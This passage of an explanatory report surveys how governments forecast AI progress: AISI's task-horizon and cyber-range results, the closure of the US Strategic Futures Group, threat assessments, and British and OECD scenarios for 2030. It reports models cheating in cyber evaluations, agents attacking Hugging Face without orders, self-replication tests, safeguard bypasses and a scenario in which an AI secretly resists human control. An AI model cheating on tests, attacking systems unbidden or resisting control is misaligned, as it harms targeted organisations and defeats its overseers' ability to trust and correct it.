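AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises with the time a person would need to do it. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. The relationship is a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, so a task twice as long needs between 1.6 and 2 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and new models differ most from old ones on those tasks. Newer models also make better use of additional tokens.

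So the cap affects the trend's slope as well as its level. For models from the preceding year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Applying that difference to the February estimate would cut the doubling time from 4.7 months to about 2.9, although AISI calculated the two figures from different sets of models. The horizon of the best models rose from roughly two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is longer than any task in the May set, so it relies on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

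Lyptus found a similar effect. The time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus raised the token limit from two million to ten million, The Decoder reports.

Undetected cheating, by contrast, can make a model's success rate overstate its hacking skill, because the model may get the answer by a shortcut that would not exist in a real system. In July 2026, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

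### The cyber ranges

An attack on a company involves dozens of steps on many computers, and a model that can do each step separately may still fail to complete the whole attack. AISI therefore also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In the best known, The Last Ones, the model has to steal data from a protected database on a corporate network. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as a chain of 32 steps in nine groups, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to the next. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

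AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a network that includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so AISI learned little about its ability to attack industrial machinery.

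A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's abilities rose substantially without a new release, which makes it harder to forecast capabilities from release dates.

Both ranges are much easier to attack than a well-run company network. The model starts with access to the network, no security staff are watching, there is little defensive software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks.

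Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports a sceptical argument from outside the institute: GPT-5.5 is about as good as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its release did not cause a catastrophe. This is a fair point against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weaker evidence against the institute's measurements, because misuse can come long after a capability appears and developers put safeguards on the versions they sell.

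### Zero Energy

AISI responded to the easy ranges by building a hard one called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has automated defences, encrypted or signed internal traffic and no deliberately planted weakness. To succeed, a model has to obtain the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can use to log in.

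On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest cybersecurity simulation. They were GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed in mid-November. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

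Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. At that price, the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allows in its exercises would cost about $6, and few criminals would give up after spending so little.

AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable as far as resources go, since a larger budget or a human helper could improve the models' performance. But several conditions made the test easier than it should have been. AISI had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal servers from the start, though without passwords. It had also switched off a Windows feature that protects passwords, and the software lacked recent security fixes.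 The network was smaller than a real company's and had no staff to notice the attack. The models' success in every completed run is impressive, but the test didn't measure whether they could have got in from outside or escaped detection.

The result also proved a forecast wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. One did so the first time AISI used the range. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare, adds that progress in 2026 had outpaced the institute's own forecasts, which it kept raising during the year. So AISI does make predictions, even though it refuses to treat its fitted curve as one. It can hardly avoid making them, because it has to guess how good models will be when a new test is ready.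 Zero Energy took five months to build, long enough for the horizon to more than double at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

AISI also said there was no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. This claim is weaker than it sounds because tests that the best models always pass cannot show a slowdown. Models had already solved nearly all the long tasks in AISI's exercises, and two had now beaten its hardest range in every completed run. As of late October 2026, AISI had posted no new doubling time since its summer work on token budgets, and a new one would require longer and harder tasks.

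### Biology, safeguards and self-replication

The Trends Report of December 2025 also covers other kinds of capability, mostly by comparing models' scores at different dates or with the scores of human experts. For example, AISI asked models to solve problems that come up in laboratory experiments. On the biology questions, experts scored 44% and the best models scored almost 90% more than that, or a little above 80%. The scores show that models have overtaken experts on these questions, but a score above 80% cannot double again, so it can't be extrapolated to forecast further progress as a task horizon can.

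In another study, people without scientific training tried to write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. The odds of writing a workable set were 4.7 times as high for those who used an AI model as for those who had only the internet, with a wide uncertainty range of 2.8 to 7.9. Because the study measured how much AI helps people, it comes closer to measuring misuse than a model's own test score does, though writing instructions is only one part of making a weapon.

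AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, though this took experts ten minutes for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Models also got better at simplified versions of the tasks they would need to copy themselves across the internet, with their success rate rising from below 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. They still struggled with the later steps, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI wrote that the Trends Report "should not be read as a forecast".

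### When government and the public learn of a trend

Until the Trends Report, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Officials can therefore learn of a change in the trend before the public does. This happened with the 4.7-month estimate, which AISI made internally in February 2026 and published in mid-May without explaining the delay. By then, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had overtaken it.

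In March 2026, an outsider planning two years ahead had AISI's doubling time of eight months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 minutes would double three times, to about two hours. An official with the February figure would have expected about five doublings and a horizon of about nine hours. The official would have prepared for models that can do a full day's hacking work alone, while the outsider would have prepared for models that need a new instruction every couple of hours.

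Both would have been too cautious, though the official would have been less so. The extra warning helps the government make its own decisions, such as how to protect its networks. But private companies own many of the other networks at risk, and they had to wait for publication. The delay was much shorter for Zero Energy. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November and published the result less than three weeks later.

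The public also gains lead time because the strongest models usually belong to companies that can restrict and monitor their use. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are harder to control because users can remove the safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Testing today's best model therefore also gives a rough forecast of what criminals will be able to download some months later.

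If the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured holds, open models will match GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, between January and April 2027. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, who expects similar capabilities in open models during 2027. Even that may be too early, since AISI warned that the gap does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps. If open models do catch up in 2027, companies have time for the quicker defensive measures, but new legislation would probably come too late.

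## US intelligence and the closure of its long-range forecasting unit

Until August 2025, the US government had a group of analysts who looked 15 to 20 years ahead, compared with two years for the NCSC's assessments. The Strategic Futures Group was part of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the joint judgements of the US intelligence agencies. The council belongs to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies. Since the director abolished the group, most of the government's publications on AI have covered existing models or the coming year.

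### What Global Trends said about AI

The group's main product was Global Trends, a public report that appeared about every four years. The series began in 1997. The seventh and latest edition, published in March 2021, covered the period to 2040. ODNI describes the reports as a framework for policymakers writing a national security strategy early in each administration. They were meant to prepare readers for several possible futures and made no specific prediction.

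For the 2021 edition, the analysts started from four forces: demographics, the environment, economics and technology. The National Intelligence Council's *Welcome to Global Trends 2040* calls such forces "somewhat knowable or forecastable with data". The analysts then asked how societies, governments and the international system might respond. The National Intelligence Council built five scenarios for 2040 from different combinations of forces, responses and uncertainties.

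The technology chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021) forecast that AI would benefit almost every part of life by 2040, from health care to transport and education, and warned of threats to privacy. It also mentioned artificial general intelligence, a system that might match or exceed a person's ability to understand and learn, but gave no date for it. Inside Defense's *New intel report sees 'global trends' impacting potential conflicts* quotes the report's broader view that technology could help with climate change and disease while displacing workers.

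The report was right about the direction of AI development but gave little idea of its speed. OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 months after the report, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face a little over five years into its 19-year forecast period. An official who read in 2021 that AI would be everywhere by 2040 could not tell whether to have defences ready by 2025 or by 2039.

The choice of scenarios was a more serious weakness than the missing dates. The five futures differed in how severe the world's problems became, how countries and other groups dealt with each other, and what governments prioritized, but none depended on whether AI advanced quickly or slowly. A scenario with very fast AI progress could have led planners to ask, for example, which agency would respond if an AI system attacked a company without orders from anyone.

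The report gave AI a small part, but it covered the whole world and dozens of subjects. The series is often credited with raising the possibility of a global pandemic in earlier editions. It deserves somewhat less credit for this than it gets, because a report that lists enough possibilities without probabilities will include some that come true. Still, the next edition would have been the first since ChatGPT's release, and it would probably have given AI more space.

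### The closure

Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced on 20 August 2025 that she was closing the Strategic Futures Group as part of a larger cut to her office. Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* reports that the office had nearly 2,000 employees when she took over in February and about 1,500 by mid-August, and would have about 1,300 after the reorganisation.

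To justify the closure, ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the reorganisation accuses the group of neglecting its purpose and says members of a "deep state" within the intelligence agencies used it to promote a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 Global Trends report and, according to the fact sheet, found that it broke professional standards of analysis to advance a political agenda "that ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities". Gabbard closed the group and cancelled the report.

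Saving money does not appear to have been the main motive for closing the Strategic Futures Group. The fact sheet gives no savings estimate for the group, but it does for four other bodies that Gabbard was shrinking or merging, from $7 million a year for the centre on foreign influence to $40 million a year for the National Intelligence University.

The first accusation, poor analysis, could be true. Weak reasoning is easy to miss in long-range reports because nobody can check the conclusions for years. But outsiders cannot judge this draft, because ODNI has not published it and the fact sheet does not specify which standards it broke or where. The second accusation, that the draft conflicted with the president's priorities, is weaker because such a conflict would not show that the draft was biased. The priorities could be mistaken instead, and the agencies' own standards require analysts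 to work independently of political considerations.

Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst, rejected the charge of partisanship in The National Interest's *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*. He argued that the reports are probably more detached from current policy disputes than any other intelligence product, except answers to narrow technical questions such as the range of an artillery piece. That detachment comes mostly from looking 15 or 20 years ahead. The reports also describe problems that governments may face but don't propose solutions.

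A forecast for 2040 can still cause political conflict, though Pillar is right that it rarely helps a president decide what to do this month. Former officials told The New York Times that the report's treatment of climate change got in the way of the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. The environment was one of the four forces in the 2021 edition, and an analyst using the same method would have found it hard to leave out. A conflict with this administration was therefore likely whether or not the analysts were partisan. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, denied that the reports had ever followed a political agenda.

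No public account suggests that the dispute involved AI. The government apparently lost its public long-range forecasts of AI as a side effect.

Straight Arrow News points out that the analysts work on the report for months under one administration so that it can appear early in the next. The next president takes office in January 2029, so a new team would need to start in 2028 at the latest to revive the series on that schedule. The new edition would still come eight years after the last one.

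The same fact sheet announced a new direction for the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. Gabbard told it to invest in practical solutions to "near-term gaps and problems" instead of long-term concepts that might not prove relevant. A separate research body is most useful for work whose benefits are too distant or uncertain for any single agency to fund, such as better ways of forecasting AI, because agencies already have reasons to pay for tools they need now. There is still a case for the change, since agencies have urgent needs and much speculative research comes to nothing.

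### Three annual threat assessments

ODNI still publishes the Annual Threat Assessment, which Congress requires. It covers every kind of threat to the United States, from drug gangs to nuclear missiles. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 editions all use the same sentence to define their scope as the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". The assessment sometimes looks further ahead, but its statements about AI rarely include a timeframe.

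| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main place of AI | A section on disruptive technology | The chapter on China | Its own section |
| Period | "The next several years" for repression | "Coming years" for influence; 2030 for China's strategy | "The coming years"; 2030 for China's aim |
| Harmful uses | Deepfakes, computer viruses, chemical weapons, surveillance, repression | False news, impersonation, cyber attacks, surveillance | Mainly military uses and cyber operations |
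| Main role of AI | A source of new dangers and a help to hostile states | A help to hostile states | A field of competition and a help to states |

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) came closest to treating AI as a threat in itself. It listed AI among the "transnational issues" that no single country causes, and warned that advances could have unintended consequences, including computer viruses and new chemical weapons. It also judged that governments were likely to use generative AI, which produces text, images and sound, to repress critics abroad. This forecast of misuse named the perpetrators but gave only a vague period of "several years".

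That assessment used information up to 22 January 2024, two days before the NCSC published its first forecast. The NCSC rated how much AI would help each group of attackers, while the US assessment mentioned AI-written viruses in a few words, without giving a date or a probability or saying who would write them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the NCSC was writing about a single subject. But a US official who wanted to know which attackers would gain most from AI would have learned more from the NCSC's forecast.

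ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) has no general section on technology and deals with AI mostly under China. It said the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support attack networks. It also judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to replace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies gave no probability that the strategy would succeed.

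ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) gave AI its own section. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) notes that AI is far more prominent than in the two earlier editions. The article's headline calls AI a top threat, but its text more accurately says that the agencies treat AI less as a separate threat than as something that affects all the others. Much of the AI section concerns American leadership, advanced computer chips and China, which it calls the most capable competitor. The section also says that AI has already influenced the choice of targets in recent conflicts, and that it could help design weapons and influence cyber operations.

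The section, published four months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, also says that humans must keep control of the machines. It adds that some uses require careful engineering to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before anyone deploys them widely. These sentences acknowledge that an AI system could cause harm without a hostile state behind it, but they give advice about safe use and don't estimate how likely such harm is or when it might happen.

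Defense One found no meaningful mention of AI's use in election interference or disinformation, which intelligence leaders had discussed at length in 2024. The administration had by then closed or cut several government efforts against disinformation, which gave agencies less reason to forecast it, so the omission does not show that the threat had shrunk.

The assessment's section on cyber threats does not mention AI, although it describes ransomware groups moving to faster attacks in larger numbers. Ten months earlier, the NCSC had been almost certain that AI would make parts of an intrusion more effective. When Gabbard presented the assessment to the Senate on 18 March 2026, she did describe an August 2025 operation whose perpetrators used an AI tool to extort governments, health services and religious institutions.

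An annual document also goes out of date quickly. The agencies used information up to 14 March 2026, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. Unless the agencies update the assessment, readers must wait until the following spring for a public judgement that accounts for such a model. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the task horizon of the best models would grow almost sixfold in a year.

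The same assessment predicts that the number of missiles able to reach the United States will rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035, nine years ahead. For AI, it predicts only that the impact will increase "during the coming years". The assessment's one-year scope therefore does not fully explain its vagueness about AI. Missiles are easier to predict because a country needs years to build them, and satellites can observe factories, silos and test flights. A company can improve an AI model within weeks, possibly without anyone outside noticing.

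This explains why the agencies did not publish an AI figure for 2035, but not why they gave no probabilities for 2027. American analysts have a scale of probability terms much like the British one, and they use "probably" and "almost certainly" throughout the rest of the assessment, but neither term appears in the AI section. The British judgement that fully automated attacks were "unlikely" may have been wrong, but readers could learn from the error, whereas the American section contains almost nothing that later readers could check against events.

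### Testing today's models

The government continued to test AI models as the long-range group closed. The main civilian tester is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department created it in June 2025 by renaming and refocusing the US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of AISI, and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons.

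The word "demonstrable" largely limits the centre to existing models, because testers can demonstrate what a model does today but not what its successor will do in 2030. In September 2025, for example, the centre reported that AI agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were far more likely than those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. A company can use that result to choose a model now, but can learn little from it about the models that will be available in three years.

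A 2026 executive order added a classified assessment of models' cyber capabilities. Secrecy lets testers use intelligence about real targets and methods, and it avoids showing attackers which models help them most. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing the results with later events, and private companies running power stations or hospitals may not learn of a dangerous improvement. AISI's results, by contrast, did become public, though late.

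Tests give some warning of the future, because open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months and repeated tests can reveal a trend. But someone has to extend that trend and work out what it means for laws and budgets, and neither the centre's mandate nor the order assigns testers that job for the years after 2028.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, who had succeeded Gabbard as director of national intelligence in August, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the term is not evidence of how capable the government expects models to become. *Trump's AI power move*, in Eastern Eye, reports that he had ordered federal agencies on 29 September to use the term where the law allows, and had also asked for a proposed official definition.

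KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) lists three other leading members of the force: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. According to Trump's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the force will report to him and his chief of staff. It will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect the interests of Americans. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will reach out to companies, consumers, religious organisations and others.

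None of this is forecasting, but one of the force's tasks could involve some. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the force has 120 days to produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role. Counted from the announcement, the deadline is the start of February 2027. The public descriptions don't specify how many years the report should cover. Four months is long enough to collect existing forecasts and test a few policies against scenarios, but probably too short to build a forecasting team. A single report also can't replace judgements that analysts revise as models improve.

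Clayton's background is in corporate law, financial regulation and criminal prosecution, though he helped to set up a cyber-security practice at his law firm. The combination of his two posts matters more than his lack of experience in AI research. As director of national intelligence, he oversees analysts who may need to warn that AI is advancing too fast for the country's defences, but as head of the force he must help keep the country in the lead. In September he told CNBC that a pause in development would not be a good strategy, because other countries would carry on, and he told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high."

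Clayton, the director, has publicly rejected a pause. He may well be right, but an analyst whose evidence supported one would have to send it to him. However, the arrangement also gives intelligence analysts an unusually direct route to the person coordinating AI policy. A warning that would once have taken months to pass between departments could reach the force in a day, which would increase the lead time. That depends on whether Clayton is willing to hear unwelcome forecasts.

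### Who looks beyond two years

As of late 2026, no public document appears to name a US government office responsible for forecasting the state of AI more than two years ahead. The August 2025 fact sheet lists which bodies would take over the work of several other centres that Gabbard shrank or merged, but it names no successor to the Strategic Futures Group.

The National Intelligence Council is the most obvious candidate to make longer-range AI forecasts, because it still exists and has often looked further ahead on other subjects. ODNI's archive lists a 2023 estimate of how North Korea might use its nuclear weapons up to 2030, and a 2024 estimate of global health over the following decade. The listed estimates run to 2024, and none has AI in its title. The council may have written a classified one since, and the annual assessments offer policymakers more information in a classified setting.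 Classified information would help the president and some members of Congress, but state governments and private operators of critical infrastructure could not use it for planning.

Outside the intelligence agencies, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology could commission a study. Its co-chair, David Sacks, was Trump's first AI adviser and, unlike Clayton, supports the idea of a slowdown. But an advisory council has no duty to keep a forecast up to date, and can't draw on secret information about foreign AI programmes as intelligence analysts can.

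The government already has testers who measure current models, analysts who know how to write about 2030, and a director who coordinates AI policy, so a long-range AI forecast would be a small and inexpensive addition. Clayton could ask the council to estimate AI capabilities and misuse to 2030, with probabilities and a public summary, without reviving Global Trends.

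## Government scenarios for AI in 2030

The British government still publishes longer-range outlooks like Global Trends, which the US government has discontinued. Staff of the British government's chief scientific adviser have produced two sets of five scenarios for AI in 2030. They wrote the first in 2023, about seven years ahead, and released the second on 15 June 2026, about four years ahead. Neither set includes an estimate of how likely any scenario is.

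### From 32 combinations to five

For the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the adviser's staff consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. They began with 27 factors that could affect how AI develops and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which matter a great deal and are hard to predict:

- what AI systems will be able to do
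- who will own them and have access to them
- how safe they will be
- how much people and businesses will use them
- how well countries will cooperate

The team then described two extreme outcomes for each of the five uncertainties. For capability, the low extreme was gradual improvement in systems that respond to people's requests, and the high extreme was an early form of artificial general intelligence that sets its own goals. This produced 32 possible combinations, too many for a policy team to use.

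To reduce the number of scenarios, the team compared every outcome with every other and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, a technique called morphological analysis. Experts thought, for example, that the public was unlikely to trust unsafe systems, which made futures with both low safety and heavy use less plausible. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

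The number of scenarios of each kind does not indicate how probable that kind is, because the experts were not voting for the most likely futures. The office deliberately left out mostly favourable futures to give policymakers problems to solve. It also left out any new action by the British government, so that officials could add their own policies and see what changed.

Building scenarios involves a lot of judgement. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, started with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 512 combinations, and reduced these to about ten scenarios. It left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did not consider these futures unlikely, but misuse mattered more to policymakers. That choice is sensible for planning, but a reader who judged the danger of open models by counting scenarios would badly overestimate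 it.

### The 2026 edition

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) keeps the method and many of the themes but uses new evidence and rewrites the stories. It treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI, and scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5. A high score for access means many companies and countries compete at the top and open models are about as good as closed ones.

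| Scenario | The world in 2030 | Capability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Progress slows, organisations give AI little freedom to act, and defenders mostly keep up with attackers. | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | Progress slows, but open models nearly catch up with closed ones and misuse spreads. | 1 | 5 |
| Augmented Growth | AI can do most remote office work, people still supervise it, and allies agree on safety standards. | 3 | 3 |
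| Transformation Economy | Equally capable AI replaces many workers, and two American companies dominate the market. | 3 | 1 |
| Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control. | 5 | 2 |

The scores are only approximate. Augmented Growth, for instance, gets 5 for international cooperation in the text but about 4 in the accompanying chart.

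The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In a stress test, officials run a policy through all five futures and note where it fails. In backcasting, they choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps needed to reach it. In the third exercise, they test a plan against a shock, such as the discovery that nobody can properly evaluate a very general AI system before its release. The office also tells officials to decide what to measure to know which future is approaching.

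The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted three of the scenarios: Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It chose these because it assumed AI would be highly capable and wanted to know how the health service would use and govern it. Its staff then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to find out whether the three futures were credible and what each would mean for patients and workers.

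### The OECD and the International AI Safety Report

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an economic policy body whose members are mostly rich countries, published a simpler set of scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, ranging from stalled to accelerating progress. It is a working paper and does not represent the OECD's official view.

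The OECD's lowest scenario assumes less progress than the lowest British one. In the 2026 British set, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than today's, so no scenario describes a stall. A ministry that expects AI to cut its staff costs by 2030 should also use the OECD's set to check what happens to its budget if the technology stops improving. A stall could still begin in 2027 or 2028, though it looks improbable after the progress of 2026.

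The OECD paper also contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to a summary that accompanies the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The safety report considers it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current pace, or accelerate sharply if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, was also among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios. The similar ranges in the three documents are therefore not independent judgements.

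The International AI Safety Report began as a yearly publication in January 2025. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and his colleagues decided that AI was changing too fast for one edition a year, so they issued shorter Key Updates in October and November 2025. The October update reported that recent gains had come largely from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power while they answer, and less from making them larger. The November update covered safeguards and found that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled that year.

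The second source of progress reported in October makes a slowdown less likely. If progress depended only on larger models, it would probably stall when companies ran out of chips or data to train them. A government that waited for the next full edition would have learned about the second source about four months later.

British readers outside government waited much longer. The office's first report is dated January 2024, but the office did not publish it until April 2025, when more than a year of the forecast period had passed.

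### The scenarios against late 2026

The 2023 scenarios can be partly checked because they described events in 2025 that would lead to particular futures. In one, a conflict disrupted the supply of advanced chips and pushed open-source developers towards methods that need less computing power. In another, a worldwide shortage of data centres led companies to build systems for specific tasks.

Neither path describes what happened in 2025. No war cut off the supply of chips, and the leading developers moved towards general-purpose agents instead of narrow systems. But cheaper open models did arrive. The Government Office for Science notes that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system whose training cost a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and that China has since become the leader in open-weight models.

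One of the original scenarios, AI Disappoints, already seems to have underestimated AI capabilities. In it, the big laboratories were only just moving beyond advanced generative AI in 2030. The office replaced it with a scenario called Slow Burn and now thinks such a clear disappointment is unlikely.

The most important match between the scenarios and real events concerns AI systems that cause harm without orders. In the 2023 scenario Unpredictable Advanced AI, agents hijack data and computing resources to reach their goals. In Open Frontier, operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then carry out attacks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a month after the office published Open Frontier, its scenario for 2030.

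However, both scenarios linked the danger mainly to open models, while the real agents belonged to a leading closed developer. Take-Off includes a closed system that escapes control, but that system outperforms experts at nearly everything. None of the scenarios focuses on a less capable closed model that attacks another company during a test, so an official who relied on them might have watched the wrong developers.

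The US also limited access to advanced AI earlier than in the scenarios. In Take-Off, the US government controls access to the most advanced systems by 2030, while in Transformation Economy tighter restrictions are possible in the following decade. The US government had barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most advanced models by 22 June 2026, a week after the scenarios appeared.

Britain has had neither the boom of Augmented Growth nor the mass unemployment of Transformation Economy. In June 2026 the office estimated that about one in four firms used AI, and it found little robust evidence that AI had caused the slowdown in hiring for jobs exposed to AI. This doesn't count against the scenarios yet, since they place most of the large economic changes in 2028 or later.

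### Fast progress with open models

The 2026 set has no scenario in which AI advances quickly and the best models are widely available, a combination that matters a great deal for misuse. In the table, the only scenario with a high score for access has the lowest score for capability. The 2023 set included such a scenario, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for both capability and access. The office merged it into Take-Off, which scores only 2 for access.

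The office expected fast progress to go with restricted access because the most advanced models need enormous amounts of data and computing power, which few companies can afford. But it also admits that the gap between open and closed models has narrowed despite rapid progress, and AISI found the same in its cyber tests. A department preparing for AI-assisted crime should therefore add the scenario the office left out, in which AI progresses quickly and advanced models are widely available.

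The middle path may also be too slow. The office says that Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy continue current trends, and in both, AI completes tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It cites a 50% task horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every seven months. If "completes" means succeeding 80% of the time, and the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, the starting point is three hours. AI would then reach a working month of 160 hours after 5.7 doublings, or 40 months, in June 2029. That agrees well with Transformation Economy, where AI reaches this level "from 2029 onwards".

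But with a doubling time of 4.2 months, which AISI calculated from METR's recent results, the same growth takes only 24 months, and models can do tasks that take a person a working month in February 2028. The office warns that its scenarios do not simply extrapolate from any one benchmark. Still, a planner who treats the middle path as steady growth may have over a year less than it suggests, at least for software and hacking.

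### What a minister can do with them

Nobody can score these scenarios the way they could score a forecast that gave Take-Off a 10% chance. The office also expects the real future to combine elements of all five, so almost any outcome will resemble something in the set. Individual details can still turn out wrong, as the turning points for 2025 did.

A wide range also lets ministers choose the future that suits them. A minister who dislikes regulation can plan for Slow Burn, and one who wants emergency powers can point to Take-Off. The health department's choice of three futures was more defensible, but it also relied on an unquantified judgement about probability. That choice meant the exercise could not show what would happen to the health service if AI improved slowly. The Government Office for Science makes a similar judgement in saying it expects a few companies to keep dominating the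 most advanced AI, which implies that Open Frontier is unlikely.

There is still a good case for considering several futures. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) quote Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, as saying that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050. By 2025, she expected this the following year. A plan that also allowed for an earlier date would have needed less correction. Negele and colleagues conclude that the early arrival of human-level AI is plausible enough to prepare for, though they don't try to predict a precise date.

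The main defence of scenarios is that they help to find policies that work tolerably well in several futures. Suppose a minister can afford one of two measures against AI-assisted hacking. She could require AI companies to check the identity of anyone who wants to use a model's full hacking abilities, or she could replace old computer systems in hospitals and councils. Her officials estimate the benefit of each measure, after costs, in millions of pounds:

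| Policy | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | 10 | −30 | 100 |
| New computer systems | 20 | 60 | 40 |

The identity checks work very well in Transformation Economy, where two companies supply most of the market. In Open Frontier, they cost more than they save because criminals can download a model that is nearly as good. The new systems are worth having in all three futures, so they are the safer choice for a minister who doesn't know which to expect.

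The answer changes if the minister has good reason to expect Transformation Economy. If its probability is p and the other two futures are equally likely, the expected benefit of the identity checks is 110p − 10, while that of the new systems is always 40. The checks are the better choice when p is above about 45%, so she only needs to judge whether the probability is above or below that level.

She can also combine the two measures by starting to replace the old systems now, having officials draft the law on identity checks, and introducing it only if the gap between open and closed models widens. AISI already measures that gap, so she would not need to pay for a new early-warning indicator.

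In 2023, the Government Office for Science recommended three measures as useful in every future: reducing bias in AI, teaching people to use it safely and cooperating with other countries. Few ministers would object to any of these. The office left harder questions, such as whether to restrict powerful open models or slow development, to politicians as trade-offs. The likelihood of each future matters most for these questions.

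## OpenAI's abuse monitoring, capability thresholds and long-range work

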